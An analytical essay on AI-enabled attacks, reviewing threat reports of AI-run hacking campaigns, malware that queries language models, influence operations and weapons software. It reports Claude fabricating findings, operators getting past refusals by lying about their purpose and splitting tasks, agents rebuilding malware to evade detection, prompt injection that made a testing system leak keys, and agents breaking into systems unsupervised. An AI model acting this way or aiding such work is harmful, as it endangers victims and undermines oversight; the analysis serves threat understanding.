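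The objection is therefore weakest for the extortionist and the French hacktivist, because neither could have bought their campaign as a kit, and hiring a team would have been costly and risky. But the extortionist was already skilled, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how skilled the hacktivist was, so their cases are better evidence that AI can replace a team than that it can help a beginner.

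Making and maintaining ransomware was probably a new ability for the ransomware seller. The seller could have paid a programmer, but would have needed that programmer again for every bug and every new version. The seller's customers gained little that they couldn't have bought elsewhere. The North Korean workers probably also gained new abilities as individuals, although their government had other ways to fill the same jobs.

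The firewall attacker could have guessed weak passwords and run free tools without AI, which mainly let them do so in far more places, so the case is weak evidence that AI gives unskilled people new abilities. The amateur malware author's case is weaker still. That person probably started with a ready-made toolkit, and Anthropic gave no evidence that the improved version could do anything that a bought one couldn't.

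None of the six cases offers good evidence that a low-skilled person broke into a well-defended organisation. The people whose lack of skill is best documented sold ransomware or held remote programming jobs. The one low-skilled intruder whose notes became public moved on when victims had fixed their security flaws.

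## How much of an AI-run operation does the AI do?

In most cases so far, a person ran the model's commands or told it what to try next. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. A year later Google reported that attackers had used AI to find and exploit software flaws with nobody involved between the two steps, though both companies' claims cover only part of an operation.

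### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but did not give a number.

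The operators built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude, tracked the results and moved on to the next stage. Many of the jobs looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences, and this deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign.

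A person started each attack by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, often for several targets at once, looked for a weakness, and wrote and tested code to exploit it. It wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened, while people reviewed the passwords and authorised access to the most sensitive systems. Claude then searched the databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, and a person approved what to take. Claude kept written records throughout, so operators could hand work over or resume after a break. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams afterwards.

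Anthropic gave timings for two of these sequences. In a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

### What "80 to 90 percent" counts

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the *tactical* work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the *total* effort. The two figures do not quite cover the same work, because tactical work presumably excludes choosing the targets and designing the framework, while total effort should include both. Anthropic inferred the split from the speed, number and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation.

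The timings imply a smaller human share, between about 1 and 14% of the hours worked. Anthropic's higher estimate may include setting up the campaign, or it may be based on something other than hours. The choice of measure matters a lot because an ordinary network scanner sends thousands of probes automatically, so a count of actions would credit software with most of the work in many attacks that predate language models. Unlike a scanner, Claude decided which weakness to pursue, wrote code to exploit it, and judged which of the stolen records were worth having.

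The count also leaves out whatever the operators did outside Claude, such as building their servers, checking results in other software or briefing the teams that took over. The AI's share of the whole operation was therefore probably lower than 80 to 90%.

Anthropic has better evidence that Claude worked alone for long stretches. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, too fast for a person to have typed each one. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, as expected if it was reading stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Neither observation shows how often a person stepped in between bursts of requests.

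Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic did not estimate how much time the checking took.

### The critics

Several security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses that let defenders look for the same intruder in their own networks. The objection is fair, because Anthropic named no victims and published no logs, so nobody outside the company and those it notified could check the account. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for several groups.

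Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the autonomy figure because he did not believe attackers could get such reliable work from models that gave everyone else refusals, flattery and nonsense. According to Anthropic, the operators got round the refusals by lying to Claude, and Claude did give them nonsense, which partly resolves his objection. The low success rate against 30 targets also fits an unreliable model that works fast.

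Beaumont also argued that the attackers had invented nothing, and that existing defences against open-source tools should still work. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard security-testing software, such as network scanners and password crackers, and that its own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude. Unlike Beaumont, Anthropic thinks connecting them matters. It expects the approach to spread because so little original engineering is needed, and it suggested that less experienced groups might now be able to run attacks like this. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that suggestion, since Anthropic also described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

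Anthropic corrected one error the day after publication. Its short public summary had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and the corrected version says that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. The original rate was hundreds of times too high, but even the corrected rate is faster than a person can work.

MITRE, an American non-profit, has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. The ATT&CK entry describes the group as "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's attribution to the Chinese state. The rest of the entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

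### Two operations from 2026

The Russian-speaking spies who took apart a stolen drone vision system belong to a group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006. Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

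When security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, spies normally have to spend time and money replacing it. GTG-20006 gave this work to AI agents, which monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware. If one could, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then redeployed it. Other automated workflows set up websites, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who had fallen for them. The human operators mainly stepped in to revise the agents' written instructions.

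Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders, because learning to detect a tool no longer slows an attacker down much. But it said attackers could outpace new detections "at least in theory", and it did not report how long they took to rebuild a tool or how often defenders caught the new version.

The group kept closer control inside victims' networks, where Claude ran commands and moved between systems under an operator's direction. The group took hundreds of gigabytes of data, including mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Microsoft had already reported in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, which used hotel wifi to reach guests of interest. Microsoft's report supports part of the account, but it is not evidence of how much of the work AI did.

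The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50014, typically gave an agent a broad goal, such as finding out what a stolen password would open, and let it explore the network, write its own programs and keep trying until it finished. According to Anthropic, the operator often did not understand the victim's systems and left the specifics to the AI. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, read reports and approved each escalation.

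With this approach, one breach of a business software company took only hours from first access to bulk theft. The affiliate who reached roughly 200 customers through a single supplier also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that agents did nearly all of that work. Thieves were already searching the internet for exposed credentials and extorting their owners before AI, so the affiliates' basic business was not new.

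### What Google calls a threshold

In September 2026, Google published a quarterly report titled *From Prompting to Autonomy*. According to CyberInsider, its main example was the campaign that harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours, where the attacker combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of ready-made agent instructions. SecurityBrief Asia described the finding as an incremental shift rather than a jump to full autonomy. Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets.

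By 16 November that had changed, and Google called its next report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The evidence for the change comes mainly from one discovery. Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google's analysts had found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which used several AI models. The system monitored popular web software for security patches, worked out what each patch fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on machines that had not yet installed it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

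Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the AI had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. Someone still had to set up the system, and the victims' data suggested an operator with a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Some of the coverage, such as *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), went further than Google and described an attack that AI ran with no human at any stage.

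It is unclear how much damage exploit_agent did. The server held stolen data, but it also held tools for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites, and some of the data may have been stolen with those. A note in the settings called the system a "pilot". Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

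In Google's other cases, AI ran individual steps of an attack. One intruder used CAIRN, an open-source agent framework, against the American aerospace sector, and another actor scanned organisations across Asia with a platform built on PentAGI. In late August, attackers exploited flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. Four days after the flaws became public, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits that AI had helped to build. The intruder gained full administrative control of one victim's network within minutes.

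Google's analysts wrote that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in traffic and code that make them easier to catch. The analysts expect the tools to become harder to detect as the models improve.

Google announced the arrival of autonomous attacks in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), but a person still runs the operation at the stage it described. Mancini's *Google* (2026), a story for The Hill, reported that the company placed the current threat at Stage 5 of a numbered scale, in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

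### From chatbot to unattended attack

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every threat actor now probably uses AI in some capacity. If he is right, investigators learn very little from the fact that an attacker used AI, and they have to record what the AI did. The cases fall roughly into the following order.

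| What the AI does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Everything else | CyberAv3ngers, 2024 |
| Writes the tools | Run or sell them | The ransomware seller, GTG-5004 |
| Runs commands in victims' networks | Direct the work throughout | The extortionist, GTG-2002 |
| Links the stages and chooses most next steps | Pick targets and approve the important steps | GTG-1002 |
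| Runs one or more stages unattended | Set up the system and use the results | exploit_agent; GTG-20006's malware rebuilding |
| Runs everything, from picking the victim to profiting | Nothing after the start | No known criminal or espionage case |

One group can appear in several rows. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, had 13 agents collecting public material on a schedule, including from American military websites. Its search for software flaws also continued while its members were away. The members took a larger part in intrusions, all against victims inside China, though their automated scanning reached governments abroad. A single autonomy percentage for the whole group would hide how much the AI's role varied between tasks.

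The last row is empty even though AI agents can break into organisations without a person directing them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, but no malicious actor had sent them.

In the stages that attackers now leave unattended, software can check the result, such as whether an exploit got in or whether a security product flagged a program. The agent can keep trying until it succeeds, and its false claims do little harm because the test exposes them. This is probably why false results hampered GTG-1002 but did not stop exploit_agent a year later. GTG-10007 similarly tested its exploits on its own copies of the target products. No such test exists for whether a stolen document matters to an intelligence service or whether a company will pay a ransom, and people mostly made those judgments themselves.

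False results are still common when nobody tests them. After developers patched two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reported that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

### What people kept, and what autonomy does not measure

In Anthropic's September 2026 cases, agents ran or coordinated most of the operations, but people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The accounts of ShinyHunters' affiliates suggest that people also kept control of the money. Besides extorting their victims, the affiliates ran a shop for stolen payment cards, and one claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies while also extorting them. AI can help criminals make money from an attack, as when Claude suggested ransom amounts to the extortionist GTG-2002.

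A more autonomous attack is not necessarily more harmful. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, partly with agents that tested websites for weaknesses unsupervised. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model. All of them failed, though the attacker did steal one vendor's access keys to several companies' models.

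One ShinyHunters affiliate used AI in a much more ordinary way than GTG-1002 and did far more damage. Claude helped the affiliate understand a software supplier's systems and build tools for exporting data in bulk, and the affiliate then took data from thousands of the supplier's customers. The attack affected so many organisations mainly because the supplier held data for all of them. GTG-1002's operation was more autonomous but got into only a handful of organisations. However, a few government or technology targets may matter more to a spy service than thousands of small firms.

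### What was new

The attack methods were old, with the partial exception of flaws that AI itself discovers, but the AI did more of the work. A chatbot user has to be present at every step, whereas GTG-1002's operators could leave Claude working for hours and return for a few minutes to make a decision. With exploit_agent, no human involvement was needed between the publication of a patch and the attack. Whether enough of this automation amounts to a new kind of ability is a separate question, but it means that an attacker's working hours no longer limit how many victims they can pursue at once.

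Comparing lists of techniques would not reveal how much of an operation the AI ran. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on its own risk scale, although the group used about as many techniques as actors it rated as medium risk. The difference was that an AI agent linked the techniques together. MITRE's catalogue has codes for scanning a network, stealing a password and copying a database, but Anthropic pointed out that it does not yet have one for an AI deciding which to do next.

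## Has AI given attackers techniques that did not exist before?

GTG-1002's operators automated methods that defenders already knew. In the threat reports, the main candidates for abilities new to the world are using malware that queries a language model while it runs and finding software flaws with AI.

### Malware that asks a model what to do

Most malware contains all its instructions, so a security company that obtains a copy can program its scanners to recognise the code. Some malware now leaves out part of its code. When it runs on a victim's computer, it sends a request to a language model and runs whatever the model returns. The reply can differ each time, so a scanner that looks for known code has less to find.

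In November 2025, Google listed five malware families with what it called novel AI capabilities. It had seen three of them in real operations and classified the other two as experimental.

| Malware | What the AI does | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect system details and copy documents | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's computer for more passwords and keys, using AI tools the victim had installed | Used in operations |
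| FRUITSHELL | Nothing for the attacker; the malware contains text meant to mislead AI security scanners | Used in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes the scripts that a ransomware program runs | Experimental |

PROMPTSTEAL is the best documented of these. Google found it in June 2025 and attributed it to APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, which was using it against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The program posed as an image generator. While the victim clicked through its menus, it requested commands from an open model on the Hugging Face platform, ran them and sent the results to the attackers' server. Google did not report how many computers it infected.

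The requests, which APT28 had written into the program in advance, were for things spyware has done for decades, such as copying documents out of a user's folders. A competent programmer could have included the commands instead, which would have been more reliable because PROMPTSTEAL ran the model's replies without checking them. The technique was new, but there is no sign that it let APT28 steal anything it couldn't have stolen with ordinary spyware. The benefit was probably that it made the program harder to detect.

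One version of the PROMPTFLUX malware was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its entire code every hour. In the samples Google analysed, the author had disabled the self-update function, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a device. Viruses have altered their own code to avoid detection since the early 1990s, though a language model might produce more varied disguises.

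Google wrote in its main report that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", but in a shorter summary it wrote that they were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". The first description fits PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, and the second fits PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK. Most of the activity in the November report fits neither. For example, one Chinese group asked Gemini for help with cloud systems it did not know well, which Google considered similar to the productivity gains it had reported in January.

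### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, Google again reported that AI was making attackers more productive. It said it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape", and had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experimental AI malware.

The February report is compatible with the November one, although it sounds like a retreat. A technique can be new without changing much, and PROMPTSTEAL is an example. The February statement about breakthroughs also did not cover ordinary criminals, who were behind the most notable case Google reported three months later.

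The February report also described a malware family called HONESTCUE, which requests code from Gemini that fetches and launches further malware. It runs that code in the computer's memory without saving a file that a scanner could inspect. Google suspected that the developer was a single person or small group with limited technical skill, probably still at the proof-of-concept stage. If that is right, people can try this kind of design without being experts.

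PROMPTSPY, a spying program for Android phones, makes better use of a model. The security company ESET discovered it, and Google examined it for the May 2026 report. The program sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and the model replies with where to tap. These taps would be hard to program in advance, presumably because screens differ from phone to phone. Conventional Android spyware relies heavily on a person to do this. Early reports described PROMPTSPY using the model only to keep itself running, but Google thinks its developers designed it for other goals too. Google did not describe any victims.

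Malware that relies on an AI model while it runs stops working properly if it can't reach the model. PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY all relied on Gemini, so Google could disable the accounts behind them. PROMPTSPY's developers had prepared for this by building in a way to replace its access keys remotely. An attacker could also run an open model on their own server, where no provider could cut it off.

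### A criminal group's zero-day

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several prominent cybercriminals had planned an attack on many organisations together. Their exploit got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The attackers still needed a valid username and password.

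Google had high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence is stronger for the writing. The teaching-style comments and the invented severity score are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

The evidence on whether AI found the flaw comes mostly from the type of flaw it was. The developer had written an exception into the software that contradicted its own login check. Conventional automated tools mainly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss mistakes like this. According to Google, language models are good at noticing when code conflicts with what its developer seems to have intended. But a careful human reader can notice that too, so the type of flaw makes it plausible that AI found it but doesn't prove it.

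There is also no public evidence that the exploit worked on a victim. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and wrote that finding it early "may have prevented its use". According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with its use. SiliconANGLE called this the first confirmed case of its kind, a stronger claim than Google made.

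### GTG-10007's search for flaws

Anthropic has better evidence of how AI found flaws for GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, because it could see the group using Claude. The group set up agents to take apart the software of network and security products, propose possible weaknesses, write code to exploit them and test it on the group's own copies of the products. When an attempt failed, the agents revised the code and tried again. Anthropic called this kind of operation an "exploit foundry" and wrote that the supply of working exploits had previously limited what attackers could do.

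One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, but Anthropic did not say how many were real. The group's research on a major product for detecting intruders gives firmer evidence, because members confirmed several previously unknown flaws in their own lab. The same programme also produced working exploits for several families of network and security appliances.

It is less clear what the group did with them. Anthropic saw the group try to exploit the same kinds of appliances at several government organisations, but did not say whether any attempt succeeded or used a newly found flaw. The group targeted about 50 organisations in all and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia, though Anthropic did not explain how.

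The evidence does not show that beginners found the zero-days, even though two members of the group were undergraduates. One of the two had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. Anthropic did not say which members ran the search for flaws, so the students may have had little to do with it.

There is less public evidence of attackers using an AI-found zero-day against real victims. The clearest candidate is a WordPress flaw that the French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029 exploited. Claude helped develop the exploit, but Anthropic did not say whether Claude or the hacktivist first noticed the flaw.

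In another case, an AI agent used two zero-days in Zammad, a customer-support program, to break into DIVD, a Dutch organisation that reports software flaws to the people affected. The agent gained full control within seconds, according to *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026). An agent that exploits a flaw may not have discovered it. Attackers can also benefit from flaws that other people's AI finds. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reported that attempted exploits surged as details of an AI-discovered PHP flaw leaked and researchers raced to patch it.

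### New flaws, old techniques

Anthropic reported these unknown flaws and wrote in the same publication that no operation depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. Both can be true because a technique is a way of finding or exploiting a whole class of mistakes, so a known technique can uncover an unknown mistake in a particular program.

The hacktivist's WordPress flaw and the criminals' zero-day were new examples of known types of flaw. The WordPress flaw was a race condition, in which a program can be made to misbehave by sending it requests at just the right moment. Programmers have known about race conditions for decades. The zero-day came from an exception that should have been left out of a security check, a mistake developers have often made.

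Some attackers use old flaws to find new ones. Google saw them experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains more than 85,000 cases from WooYun, a Chinese site where researchers reported flaws between 2010 and 2016. The add-on steers the model towards similar flaws. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting stock of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

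With AI, people who couldn't find software flaws before may now find new ones of an old type. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), who has no coding experience, describes how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on in six hours. More than 40,000 sites used the add-on, and he reported the flaw. Otto edits a cybersecurity news site, so he knew more about the subject than most people, and he was not trying to attack anyone. But unlike the threat reports, his case includes a reliable account of what the person could do beforehand. The ability to find such flaws was new to Otto, though professional researchers had long had it.

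A similar change is plausible for GTG-10007 and the hacktivist, but nobody has published enough about their earlier abilities to show it. Anthropic considers AI producing exploits at scale a less pronounced danger than the speed and breadth that AI adds to every stage of an attack.

### What would count as new to the world?

A new zero-day isn't enough to show that AI has given attackers a new technique. Each one is a flaw that no known attacker has used before, but attackers were finding zero-days long before language models existed. Otto reported that Google counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025. The monthly figure rose to 11 earlier in 2026 and to 22 in August. AI may well account for part of the increase, but the count doesn't show how anyone found the flaws.

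A stricter test is whether AI let an attacker do something to a real victim that a skilled and well-funded team could not have done without it, even with plenty of time. No public case clearly passes. PROMPTSTEAL reached real victims with a new technique but was used for ordinary espionage. Skilled researchers could have found the same flaws as GTG-10007 by reading the same software, though probably far more slowly. Google's exploit_agent case also fails, because people already knew how to work out an attack from a published patch. The new part was that no person had to do it.

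AI has, however, created new techniques by giving attackers a new target. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who targeted AI companies, planted instructions where an AI vendor's automated testing system would read them, and the system disclosed the access keys it held. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it could not have existed before organisations began letting language models read untrusted text and act on it. The attacker's later campaign against other AI companies used the same approach with small changes. FRUITSHELL's misleading text for AI scanners and QUIETVAULT's use of the victim's own AI tools are related techniques.

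Prompt injection doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, because defenders already knew about it. It also isn't uplift in the usual sense, because it depends on the victim using AI, and an attacker could write the instructions by hand.

The threat reports may also understate what newer models can do for attackers. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and every hacking case in its September 2026 report involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The most convincing evidence of a new technique would be an exploit recovered from a victim's network that fits no known class of flaw, along with records showing that a model proposed it. Incident responders usually have the exploit and AI providers have the records, so confirming such a case would probably require them to work together.

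## Does the pattern hold for propaganda, weapons and biology?

In the hacking cases, AI mostly supplied labour, which most attackers lacked. Propagandists, weapons engineers and biologists may be short of something else, such as knowledge, materials, a way to test their work, or an audience. If so, a model that does the work of a hundred employees may change what they achieve very little.

### Propaganda

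OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform. A typical Category Two operation posts on several platforms, but real users don't spread the content. In Category Three, real users begin to spread it. Mainstream media repeat the content in Category Four, and celebrities or other prominent people amplify it in Category Five. Category Six covers operations that lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or that include a call for violence. A rating does not show whether anyone changed their mind, or how much of the content AI wrote.

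In May 2024, LAist quoted OpenAI's Nimmo as saying that AI helps operators produce and translate content but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution.

The French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites had the same problem. Its operators paired each site with an account on X and used more than 250 other fake accounts to comment. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. Anthropic rated the network Category Two and said it had acted before the operators could build an audience. But the operators registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so they probably had several months to find readers.

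Before language models, this much content required a large staff. At its height during the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 pieces a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At that rate, the French network's 8,913 articles would have taken about nine weeks. The comparison is rough because the Agency's output included memes and comments. Despite its volume, the French network had almost no readers, while the Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users.

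In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that did reach people, one run from Russia and one from Iran. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that these were the first influence campaigns OpenAI considered high-impact. OpenAI rated the Iranian operation a Four. It rated the Russian one a Five, the highest rating it had given, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

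The Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and who wrote much of what the centre published, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

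The operators' reports to their bosses are poor evidence of success, since operators have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI therefore looked into the campaigns they described. Campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

The Iranian operation allows a closer comparison because the same people used the same model in two ways. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. Nobody knows how many of those followers read the articles, but the publications had an audience that the fake commenters lacked. OpenAI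 wrote that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

The ratings that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in 2026 fit the same explanation.

| Operation | How the content reached people | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One | Anthropic |
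| The French agency's news sites | The network's own sites and X accounts | Two | Anthropic |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Videos on several social media platforms | Three | Anthropic |
| Pro-Russian content in the Central African Republic | A radio station, Telegram and local news outlets | Four | Anthropic |
| Iran's invented journalists | Small and midsize online publications | Four | OpenAI |
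| Russia's research centre in Latin America | News outlets, local staff and fake leaks | Five | OpenAI |

Investigators linked both Russian operations in the table to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's propaganda work. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group created and funded the Central African radio station in 2017, years before Claude was available. The station already had listeners before it used Claude, but the AI probably saved its managers time. The station's Russian-speaking coordinator had Claude write scripts, draft employment contracts that demanded political loyalty, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

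Even before AI, propagandists could get text easily by stealing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and the campaign was rated at the lower end of Category Three.

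Operators can also pay to reach an audience. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reported that Spanish-language articles written with ChatGPT had appeared on Latin American news sites, some as sponsored content.

AI matters more where language or conversation is the obstacle. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied people who make political content in India and people who counter propaganda in Taiwan, and found that AI made it more efficient to work across languages and formats and helped content evade detection. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and imitate his style. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they weren't talking to him. Staff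 would have needed a long time to do this by hand. The operators didn't need to find an audience, since the contacts already trusted the activist.

### One propaganda site before and after AI

Unlike the threat reports, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could measure an operation's output before and after it adopted AI. The paper studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but was part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, the site's operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the Gateway Pundit and RT. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media, often with a political slant. The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, one of which named GPT-3.

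Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This estimate is fairly cautious because output had fallen in the two months before the switch, and the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The researchers' measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, although they called it almost double.

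To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. The operators had more than doubled their output with no measurable loss of persuasiveness or credibility.

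This is good evidence of a productivity gain, although the researchers could not rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time. It is weaker evidence about influence, because the participants had agreed to read an article and the survey could not measure whether anyone would have come across it otherwise. The comparison between AI rewriting and copying also provides little evidence about how GPT-3 compared with a propagandist who wrote original articles.

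DC Weekly's best-known success was an invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues think the site's rewritten news served mainly as a backdrop for stories like this, by making the site look like a real news outlet. If they are right, publishing more articles can help an operation win trust even when few people read most of them. But the study didn't measure how much the additional articles helped the invented stories spread.

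### Conventional weapons

Anthropic's September 2026 report also contains six weapons cases, three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop software for weapons. In the other two they used it to collect intelligence or buy equipment.

In the Yemen case, GTG-87001, a cell was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. The members used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software, which steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. They divided the work among several instances of Claude, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but some got through, partly because the members hid what the software was for.

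The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the members returned within hours to ask Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

AI filled a gap in software engineering for a programme that already had most of what it needed. The cell had rocket hardware, somewhere to launch it and people who understood it. Anthropic wrote that the actors in all four development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Software engineers willing to work on missiles in northern Yemen are presumably hard to find, so the gain in labour may have been large, but Anthropic did not estimate how long the work would have taken without Claude. The cell had also built simulation tools that run without Claude, so its members kept at least some of the means to continue after Anthropic banned their accounts.

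Testing limited this cell far more than it limited the hackers. When GTG-10007's agents wrote an exploit that failed, they could revise it and retry it on the group's own copy of the product, but a failed rocket test uses up a rocket. Simulation can replace some flights, but engineers need real ones to find out where the simulation is wrong.

Software is a bigger obstacle for some weapons than for others. A group of Russian freelancers used Claude to build control software for a swarm of attack drones, tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Small drones are much easier to obtain than ballistic missiles, so the software may well have been the harder part for this group. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build a suite of about 16 programs for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences, and later changed the default scenario to 12 targets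 in Taiwan. The suite required no manufacturing, but its usefulness depends on the accuracy of its radar data.

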